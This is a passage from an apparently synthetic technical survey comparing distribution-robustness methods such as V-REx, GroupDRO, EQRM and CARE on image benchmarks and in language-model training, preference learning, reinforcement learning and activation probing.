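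These datasets have too few environments for meaningful quantiles, but one can compare accuracy on the hardest environment in each. Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy there was 48.9% for V-REx, 48.8% for ERM and 48.0% for GroupDRO. By this measure V-REx no longer trails ERM, but it has no real advantage over it.

### Hundreds of cameras

WILDS has datasets with enough environments to study the whole distribution of risks. In iWildCam, the task is to identify 182 animal species in pictures from 243 training cameras and 48 new test cameras. Eastwood and colleagues measured the risk on each test camera:

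| Method | Mean risk | Median | 0.9-quantile | Worst camera | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 | 71.5% |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 | 67.7% |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 | 73.3% |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 | 71.3% |

GroupDRO did worse than ERM on every measure, including risk on the worst camera, so it did not trade average accuracy for a better worst case. Minimising risk on the worst training camera apparently does little to reduce risk on the worst new one, perhaps because the hardest of the 243 training cameras has unusual problems that new cameras don't share.

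GroupDRO also did badly on OGB-MolPCBA, a WILDS dataset for predicting the properties of molecules. Its mean precision was 22.3%, compared with 27.3% for ERM. The dataset's 44,930 training environments contain an average of only 3.6 molecules each, so GroupDRO's risk estimates are extremely noisy.

EQRM's results on the molecules are better evidence for the objection to averages. With $\alpha=0.99$, its mean risk was 0.053, slightly worse than ERM's 0.051, but its worst-case risk was 7.16, compared with 16.04 for ERM. Eastwood and colleagues did not include V-REx in either comparison.

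### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A method may handle one kind of difference between training and test environments but not another. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. In a *diversity shift*, some features appear only in training or only at test, such as a new drawing style. In a *correlation shift*, the features appear in both but their relation to the label changes, as with colour in Colored MNIST. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

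Both shifts can be measured. Let $z$ stand for the features that do not determine the label, with density $p$ in training and $q$ at test. Let $\mathcal S$ be the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal T$ the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

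Both measures range from 0 to 1. For a version of Colored MNIST where the colour does not match the label in 10% of training images and 90% of test images, the diversity shift is zero because both colours occur in both environments. Each colour has probability 0.5, and the probability of each label given the colour changes by 0.8, so the correlation shift is $\frac12\times2\times0.5\times1.6=0.8$.

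With real images, no one knows in advance which features matter. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to tell the two environments apart and apply the formulas to the features it learns. In the example, this gave an estimated correlation shift of 0.67 and no diversity shift. When they instead turned the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the correlation shift was zero.

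Most of the existing datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift. They then compared 16 methods on seven datasets, using a smaller network than DomainBed's. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Main shift | Dataset | ERM | V-REx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | PACS | 81.5 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Diversity | Office-Home | 63.3 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
| Diversity | Terra Incognita | 42.6 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
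| Diversity | Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | 94.7 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
| Correlation | Colored MNIST | 29.9 | 56.3 | 32.5 |
| Correlation | CelebA, modified | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Correlation | NICO (animals and vehicles) | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.0 |

Ye and colleagues gave a method one point for each dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and subtracted one for each dataset where it trailed ERM by more than that. V-REx and GroupDRO both scored −1 under diversity shift and +1 under correlation shift. They were the only methods to score above zero under correlation shift.

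The scores seem to fit the specialisation one would expect from theory, but both positive ones come from Colored MNIST alone, where the researchers selected models on the test environment. The scoring also does not reflect the size of a gain, so GroupDRO's 2.6-point gain on Colored MNIST counts as much as V-REx's 26.4, even though GroupDRO's accuracy of 32.5% is far below chance. On CelebA and NICO, neither method clearly differed from ERM. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

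### Weak methods or unsuitable tests?

One explanation for these results is that the benchmarks rarely contain the shift that V-REx targets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not how they relate to the labels. A network trained on photographs may fail on cartoons because it has never seen anything like them. It can have equal risks on photographs, paintings and sketches without having learned what a cartoon dog looks like. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether one should expect a network to generalize to such unfamiliar images, and suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more useful test.

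Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many domain-generalisation benchmarks are misspecified. Testing in a new environment isn't enough to show whether a classifier relies on spurious features. In Colored MNIST, for example, if the colour were wrong in 20% of test images, a classifier that used only colour would be right 80% of the time and one that used only shape 75%. The robust, shape-based classifier would score higher only if the colour were wrong in more than 25% of test images.

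The shortage may be specific to images. In the census-style data that Liu and colleagues studied, changes in the relation between inputs and labels are the norm. Tests on such data would be informative, but they might not favour V-REx, because many of these changes come from variables missing from the data.

Other evidence suggests that the methods themselves are weak. V-REx and GroupDRO did not outperform ERM on CelebA or NICO, although correlation shift dominates both datasets. GroupDRO did worse than ERM even on the worst iWildCam camera. The DomainBed datasets also leave some room for improvement, since CORAL, which matches the statistics of a network's features across environments, averaged 64.6% on the five real datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM.

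*Fishr* reports beating ERM on all five datasets. It penalises differences between environments in the variance of the loss gradients, which also brings the risks closer together. Equalising risks is therefore compatible with good results on these datasets, but the improvement can't be attributed to equal risks alone, because Fishr also aligns the curvature of the loss around the solution across environments.

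Better benchmarks would also need better model selection. Colored MNIST contains the shift that V-REx targets, but V-REx scored the same as ERM when model selection used only the training environments. A fair test probably needs a validation environment that contains some of the expected shift and is separate from the training and test environments. Ye and colleagues used this kind of validation for Camelyon17 and NICO, and neither V-REx nor GroupDRO had a clear advantage on NICO.

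A more basic possibility is that some problems have no single predictor that works well everywhere. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this assumption. Its method, LADDER, learns one set of features for predicting the label and another for describing an environment's style. It trains a separate classifier for each training environment, then uses unlabelled test images to find the training environments with the most similar style. It combines the classifiers from those environments to make the prediction, giving more weight to the closest matches.

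Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on two WILDS datasets, with five runs per method. FMoW is the land-use task with satellite images, and for iWildCam they used 64 training cameras. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | FMoW, overall | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| EQRM | 46.9 | 28.9 | 40.8 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
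| LADDER | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.7 |

IRM and EQRM again did not beat ERM by a meaningful amount. EQRM's earlier advantage on iWildCam did not reappear, but this experiment used fewer cameras and a different loss. The results for ERM and EQRM also varied by five to seven points between runs. Jiang and colleagues did not test V-REx or GroupDRO.

LADDER uses unlabelled test images, but this advantage hardly mattered on FMoW, where giving every classifier equal weight achieved most of the gain without them. On iWildCam, matching the styles added 17 points over equal weights. This improvement seems to be mainly on common species, because LADDER's F1 score averaged over species was 11.6%, barely above ERM's 11.2%. Still, the large gain from matching suggests that different cameras require different predictions, in which case no penalty on a single shared model would be enough.

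## Uses in training and probing language models

Researchers have also applied GroupDRO and variance penalties to language models, where the groups can be anything from text sources to sets of maths problems. Many of these uses aim at better average performance rather than robustness to distribution shift:

| Use | Groups | What the method compares | What the tests mainly measure |
|---|---|---|---|
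| Setting the proportions of training data | Sources of text | Loss above that of a reference model | Average performance |
| Learning from preferences | The countries people come from | Loss on pairs of responses | The worst group, among countries seen in training |
| Training on maths problems | Problems with similar success rates | Reinforcement-learning loss | Average performance |
| Combining several rewards | None | Different rewards for one response | Average performance |
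| Finding concepts in a model's activations | Prompt styles, sentence types or people described | Loss of a linear classifier | Accuracy after a shift |

### Setting the proportions of training data

Language models train on a mix of web pages, books, code and other sources, and developers have to decide how much of each to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set these proportions with GroupDRO in three steps:

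1. Train a small reference model on the default proportions.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with GroupDRO, using the sources as groups. The loss for each source is an estimate of excess risk, the proxy's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Average the group weights over the proxy's training run, and use them as sampling proportions for ordinary training of a much larger model.

Subtracting the reference loss keeps a source from gaining weight just because its text is hard to predict. For example, if three sources have reference losses of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 and proxy losses of 1.1, 2.6 and 3.1, one update based on the differences gives weights of 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27, assuming equal starting weights and DoReMi's step size of 1. An update based on the proxy loss alone would give 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57, putting the most weight on the third source even though the proxy loss there is only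 0.1 above the reference loss.

In practice, DoReMi sets the loss difference to zero for every token that the proxy predicts better than the reference model. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher on half the tokens and 0.5 lower on the rest, the true average difference is zero, but DoReMi computes 0.25. A source can therefore gain weight just because the two models do better on different tokens.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a collection of 22 sources. They used models with 280 million parameters to set the proportions for a model with 8 billion, which added 8% to the compute needed for training. The share of Pile-CC, a set of web pages, rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of ArXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Using the new proportions instead of the default ones lowered the large model's average loss across sources from 1.64 to 1.40 and its loss on the worst source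 from 1.71 to 1.46. The loss fell even on sources whose share had shrunk, perhaps because a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text.

DoReMi raised average accuracy on five language tasks by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The gain was smaller on a second dataset, which had eight sources. One round of DoReMi did about as well there as equal proportions, and a second round matched proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

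These results don't show that GroupDRO itself trains better language models. At one billion parameters, the proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary model on all 22 sources, with a worst-source loss of 2.11 compared with 1.94. But an ordinary model trained on the proxy's proportions beat the baseline on 19 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect that changing how often examples appear works better than scaling their losses.

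The proportions also depend on the size of the proxy model. With a one-billion-parameter proxy, most of the extra weight went to a different set of web pages, and the 8-billion-parameter model's loss on its worst source was 1.58 instead of 1.46. *DoGE* (2023), which proposes a rival method, found that DoReMi gave Common Crawl web pages 27% of the weight with a 60-million-parameter proxy and 38% with an 82-million-parameter one.

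### Later tests of DoReMi

Later comparisons were less favourable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources. The table gives average test perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The last column shows what happened when DoReMi learned its proportions from much shorter runs:

| Sources | Equal proportions | Change with DoReMi | Change with DoReMi, short runs |
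|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| GitHub, C4 web pages | 36.0 | +5.3 | +1.8 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| ArXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | +1.2 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

DoReMi slightly beat equal proportions in three of the six cases, but two of its three failures were large. Chen and colleagues point out that DoReMi's update rule implicitly assumes that training on one source lowers the loss only on that source. In fact, training on books also helps a model predict web pages.

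Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, compared DoReMi with simpler rules using 8-billion-parameter models. The best rule for English was UniMax, which spreads weight across sources as evenly as possible while limiting how often any source repeats. It averaged 67.1% on a set of English benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for hand-picked proportions and 65.6% for DoReMi. DoReMi also came last on two multilingual tests. For code, it put over 80% of the weight on one of 43 programming languages, so the researchers did not train a model on its proportions.

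In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) tested DoReMi with three different sets of starting proportions. They trained models of up to 4.1 billion parameters, both with plentiful data and with so little data that it had to be repeated. UniMax had the best average rank across tasks in both settings.

DoReMi's early success may be partly because The Pile's default proportions were easy to beat. *RegMix* (2024) reports that DoReMi's published proportions, adjusted for sources no longer available, beat the default on five of nine benchmarks, while training on Pile-CC alone beat the default on six. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from using more web text.

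These later tests mostly measure average performance, so they are weak evidence of whether DoReMi protects the worst source. But most developers want a data mix that gives good average performance. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) took a different approach for the Olmo 3 language models. They trained many 30-million-parameter models on different proportions, fitted a regression to predict their results, and chose the proportions with the best predicted average over 52 tasks. They recommend training three small models per source, plus three more, which comes to 69 for The Pile's 22 sources. DoReMi needs only two, though they are somewhat larger.

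### Learning from people who disagree

After this first stage, developers usually train a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. One common method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). If people preferred response $y_w$ to $y_l$ for the prompt $x$, its loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

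where $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more strongly than it did before.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average DPO loss with the largest average loss in any group of people. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A, 20% prefer response B, and the model can't tell the two groups apart. Ordinary DPO learns a probability of 0.8 that A is preferred, which gives a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The robust version learns a probability of 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. This is fairer as measured by the largest group loss, but the model no longer ranks either response above the other.

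Ramesh and colleagues avoid this stalemate by adding the person's group to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. Unlike with ordinary GroupDRO, the model must then be given the group when someone uses it. A flexible enough model could fit every group's answers, so the robust objective matters mainly when some groups have less data or are harder to learn. They acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

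The first test used synthetic data with two groups. The method had a lower worst-group loss than either ordinary training or training with fixed weights based on group size. Its advantage over fixed weights was smaller when the groups differed only in size, the one difference those weights correct.

To test this on real opinions, they used survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to prefer each country's most popular answer over a random alternative. They used a variant of DPO with a squared loss, which aims for a fixed value of $h$ instead of pushing it ever higher. Over five runs, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy than the ordinary version in the worst-performing country.

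This test measures robustness to a change in the mix of known countries, but not to a new country. The comparison on real data left out fixed weights, which might have achieved some of the same gain. The researchers also trained on each country's most popular answer, which removed all disagreement within the country. If they had trained on individual answers, a country that split evenly on every question would have had a DPO loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model did, which is the noisy-group problem again.

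*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) builds on the same general idea but needs no group labels. The method divides each response into up to eight spans, cutting at tokens to which the model assigned low probability. It then gives more weight to the spans with the highest losses, subject to a divergence limit. One version minimises the mean span loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation, the same form that the earlier divergence limit on group proportions produced.

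Jin and colleagues tested for distribution shift, though not for the worst group. They trained Llama3-8B on maths problems and tested it on problems with a different prompt format, in Spanish, or at a harder level. The robust step raised accuracy by up to 5.5 points. In a separate test on code, the standard-deviation version raised accuracy on the MBPP benchmark from 60.6% to 69.0%, but ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions reached 69.4%. At least on that benchmark, the gain seems to come from making up for a weak baseline.

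### Reasoning problems grouped by success rate

Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a popular method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a problem, and each response gets a score based on how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If one of four responses is correct, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely.

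A group in GRPO is the set of responses to one problem, whereas a group in GroupDRO would be a set of problems. (Ramesh and colleagues' preference method, also abbreviated to GRPO, is unrelated.) Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of group in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their method, *Prompt-GDRO*, tracks the model's recent *pass@8* on each problem, which is the rate at which at least one of eight responses is correct. It sorts the problems into bins by this rate, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and re-sorts them as the model improves.

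Prompt-GDRO then keeps a running average of each bin's mean loss and multiplies the scores $A_j$ by a weight that grows exponentially with it. This approximately minimises a smoothed version of the worst-bin loss,

$$\frac1\eta\ln\sum_{b=1}^{B}e^{\eta L_b},$$

where $L_b$ is the loss in bin $b$. The smoothed value exceeds the largest loss by at most $\ln B/\eta$, which is 0.46 for ten bins and $\eta=5$.

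GroupDRO's usual guarantee doesn't apply here, because the problems in each bin change. The success rate in the 0–10% bin can never rise much above 10%, since problems the model gets better at move to another bin. A low worst-bin loss therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular kind of problem.

The loss is also an odd measure of difficulty. The scores for each problem add up to zero, so at the start of an update the GRPO loss averages zero on both easy and hard problems, apart from a penalty for moving away from the original model. The differences between bins must come from that penalty and changes during the update. If every response to a problem is wrong, all its scores are zero, so the model can't learn from those responses however heavily the problem is weighted.

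Much of the weight went to bins 6 to 8, which the paper defines as problems with a pass@8 of 60–90%. The paper calls these bins the frontier of what the model can solve, although one caption describes bin 0 as solved problems, which would reverse the scale. Either way, the method seems to work more by focusing on problems the model can still learn from than by protecting the worst group.

A second method, *Rollout-GDRO*, changes how many responses the model writes for each problem, while keeping the average at four. Extra responses make the training signal less noisy. If $v_b$ measures the noise in bin $b$, the total noise is lowest when the number of responses is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For example, if half the problems have $v=1$ and half have $v=9$, the best allocation is two responses per problem in the first half and six in the second, which cuts the noise by 20% compared with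 four each. Rollout-GDRO divides up computation and does not directly minimise the worst group's risk.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3-Base models on about 14,000 maths problems and tested them on mathematics and science benchmarks. They evaluated the two methods separately. The table gives pass@8 in per cent, with the relative improvement over GRPO:

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
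|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 (+9.74%) | 56.14 (+10.64%) |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 (+13.13%) | 62.27 (+10.59%) |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 (+8.96%) | 67.75 (+9.20%) |

Prompt-GDRO gained 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. These gains are substantial, but they are in average performance at each run's best checkpoint. Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a smaller study on the MATH benchmark. With one response per problem, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for a version of GroupDRO with fixed classes as groups, and 39.6% for Prompt-GDRO.

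### Variance across rewards

Reinforcement learning often combines several rewards, such as those for accuracy, completeness and correct formatting. If training uses their average, a very good score on one can hide a failure on another. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) addresses this by penalising responses with uneven rewards.

RVPO first standardises each reward across the responses to a prompt. If a response has standardised rewards $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$, its overall score is

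$$-\frac1k\ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^Me^{-kZ_j}\Big)\;\approx\;\bar Z-\frac k2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z_1,\dots,Z_M).$$

The approximation holds when the differences between rewards are small. As $k$ approaches zero, the score approaches the average reward, and as $k$ grows, it approaches the lowest reward. For example, two responses with rewards of (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) both average 0.5, but with $k=1$ the first scores −0.36 and the second 0.5.

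RVPO's approximate formula looks much like V-REx's, but it measures variance across different rewards for the same response rather than across environments. Equal rewards do not show how the model will perform after a distribution shift.

The exact score also avoids one of V-REx's drawbacks, because raising any single reward always raises the score. Montero and colleagues tested another version that subtracts $\beta$ times the variance directly, and in that version raising a reward can lower the score. With $\beta=1$, this happens once the reward is more than 0.5 above the average. For the response with rewards of (2, −1), lowering the first reward would improve the score.

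They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, with another language model judging each response on 5 to 17 criteria. The table gives average scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions, over five runs. "Best" is the best checkpoint in each run and "final" is the end of training:

| Method | 3B, best | 3B, final | 7B, best | 7B, final | 14B, best | 14B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
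| One overall grade (GRPO) | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Average of standardised rewards (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest standardised reward | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Direct variance penalty | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| RVPO | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO mainly reduces the drop in performance late in training. Its best checkpoints match or only slightly beat those of the strongest alternative, and its 0.012-point lead over a single overall grade at 14 billion parameters is within the variation between runs. On a tool-calling task with only two rewards, RVPO learned the required format faster but reached about the same final accuracy as the other methods.

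Like GroupDRO, RVPO can give too much weight to a noisy component. When Montero and colleagues corrupted one of the criteria, its weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO. Using only the lowest reward raised it to 2.10 times an equal share, so RVPO, the softer method, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Finding concepts in a model's activations

The last use is closest to the original purpose of V-REx. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Many concepts, such as whether a request is harmful, seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these activations. Researchers usually find this direction by training a *probe*, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the activations $h$. A probe trained on one kind of text often fails on another.

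Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, treat different kinds of text as environments and compare a probe's cross-entropy loss in each. They argue that a probe can fail because it has learned a spurious feature, which is the problem V-REx and IRM are meant to solve, or because the model represents the concept differently in different contexts. In the second case, restricting the probe to a single direction discards useful information.

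A two-dimensional example shows the second problem. Suppose a concept moves the activations by (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in one environment and by (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in the other, with noise of variance 1 in each dimension. A probe that uses only the first dimension has an error rate of 16% in both environments. V-REx would not penalize it, since the risks are equal, but a separate probe for each environment would have an error rate of only 8%. If the concept moved the activations by (0, 1) in one environment and (0, −1) in the other, no single direction would beat guessing in both.

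Their method, *CARE*, therefore learns one shared direction $w_0$ and an extra direction $w_z$ for each environment $z$, at right angles to the shared one. The combined probe predicts the concept from

$$w_0^\top h+w_z^\top h+b,$$

where $b$ is a constant. When the environment is unknown, CARE can use the shared direction alone. It can also add a penalty to the shared direction based on V-REx, IRM or GroupDRO. The GroupDRO version penalises the gap between the largest loss and the average.

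Karlekar and colleagues tested probes for three concepts: whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, whether a request is harmful, and whether a statement is toxic. For the first, the environments were simple and complex sentences. For the second, they were direct requests and requests disguised, for instance, as role-play. In training, 95% of the examples in each of these environments had the same label, so nearly all the disguised requests, for example, were harmful. They then tested the probes on data where the link between environment and label was the same, absent or reversed. For toxicity, the environments were the eight groups of people that the statements described, and the proportions of these groups changed at test time.

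The table shows part of the results, as accuracy in per cent:

| Concept and model | Link at test time | Ordinary probe | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 (layer 10) | Same | 93.2 | 92.5 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 (layer 10) | None | 56.6 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 53.4 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 (layer 10) | Reversed | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 13.2 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
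| Singular or plural, Ministral-3B | Reversed | 7.2 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 79.4 | 6.1 |
| Harmful request, Gemma-2B | Same | 94.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| Harmful request, Gemma-2B | Reversed | 46.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 81.5 | 43.4 |
| Harmful request, Qwen2.5-7B (layer 15) | Reversed | 37.2 | 30.7 | 40.8 | 35.7 | 51.5 | 47.3 |
| Toxic statement, Ministral-3B | Different groups common | 72.6 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 73.2 |

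V-REx, IRM and GroupDRO were rarely much better than an ordinary probe, and all usually failed when the link reversed. One of CARE's two versions was significantly better than every other method in 28 of 30 comparisons. This evaluation tests robustness directly, and the differences are large.

However, neither V-REx nor GroupDRO could be expected to work with the groups used in the first two tasks. A probe that detects only the type of sentence, and predicts the most common label for that type, has an error rate of 5% in both training environments. Its risks are low and equal, so neither method would be likely to reject it. Dividing each environment by label, as with the four groups in Waterbirds, would have exposed the shortcut. The results show that CARE makes better use of these environments, but not that it would beat GroupDRO with well-chosen groups.

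CARE's advantage doesn't depend mainly on a penalty borrowed from the other methods. For Gemma-2B on harmful requests, validation selected no penalty, and the shared direction still reached 81.5% under the reversed link. The extra directions probably capture much of the difference between environments, leaving a cleaner shared direction.

The shared direction also worked best on text from new environments. It had the highest accuracy in 11 of 15 comparisons on toxic statements about five groups of people absent from training. With Gemma-2B, it reached 79.7% accuracy on a new set of 400 safe and unsafe prompts, compared with 66.5% for V-REx, 65.8% for GroupDRO and 65.7% for an ordinary probe.

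The evidence that real contexts need different directions is weaker. Karlekar and colleagues built artificial concepts with known structure and measured how much accuracy fell when the combined probe used the wrong environment's extra direction. Accuracy barely fell when the concept was the same in both environments and fell sharply when it differed, so CARE can detect such differences. But on the real concepts, the combined probe consistently beat the shared direction only for GPT-2. It did far worse for Gemma-2B and Ministral-3B when the link reversed, probably because the extra directions had also learned which label was common in each environment.
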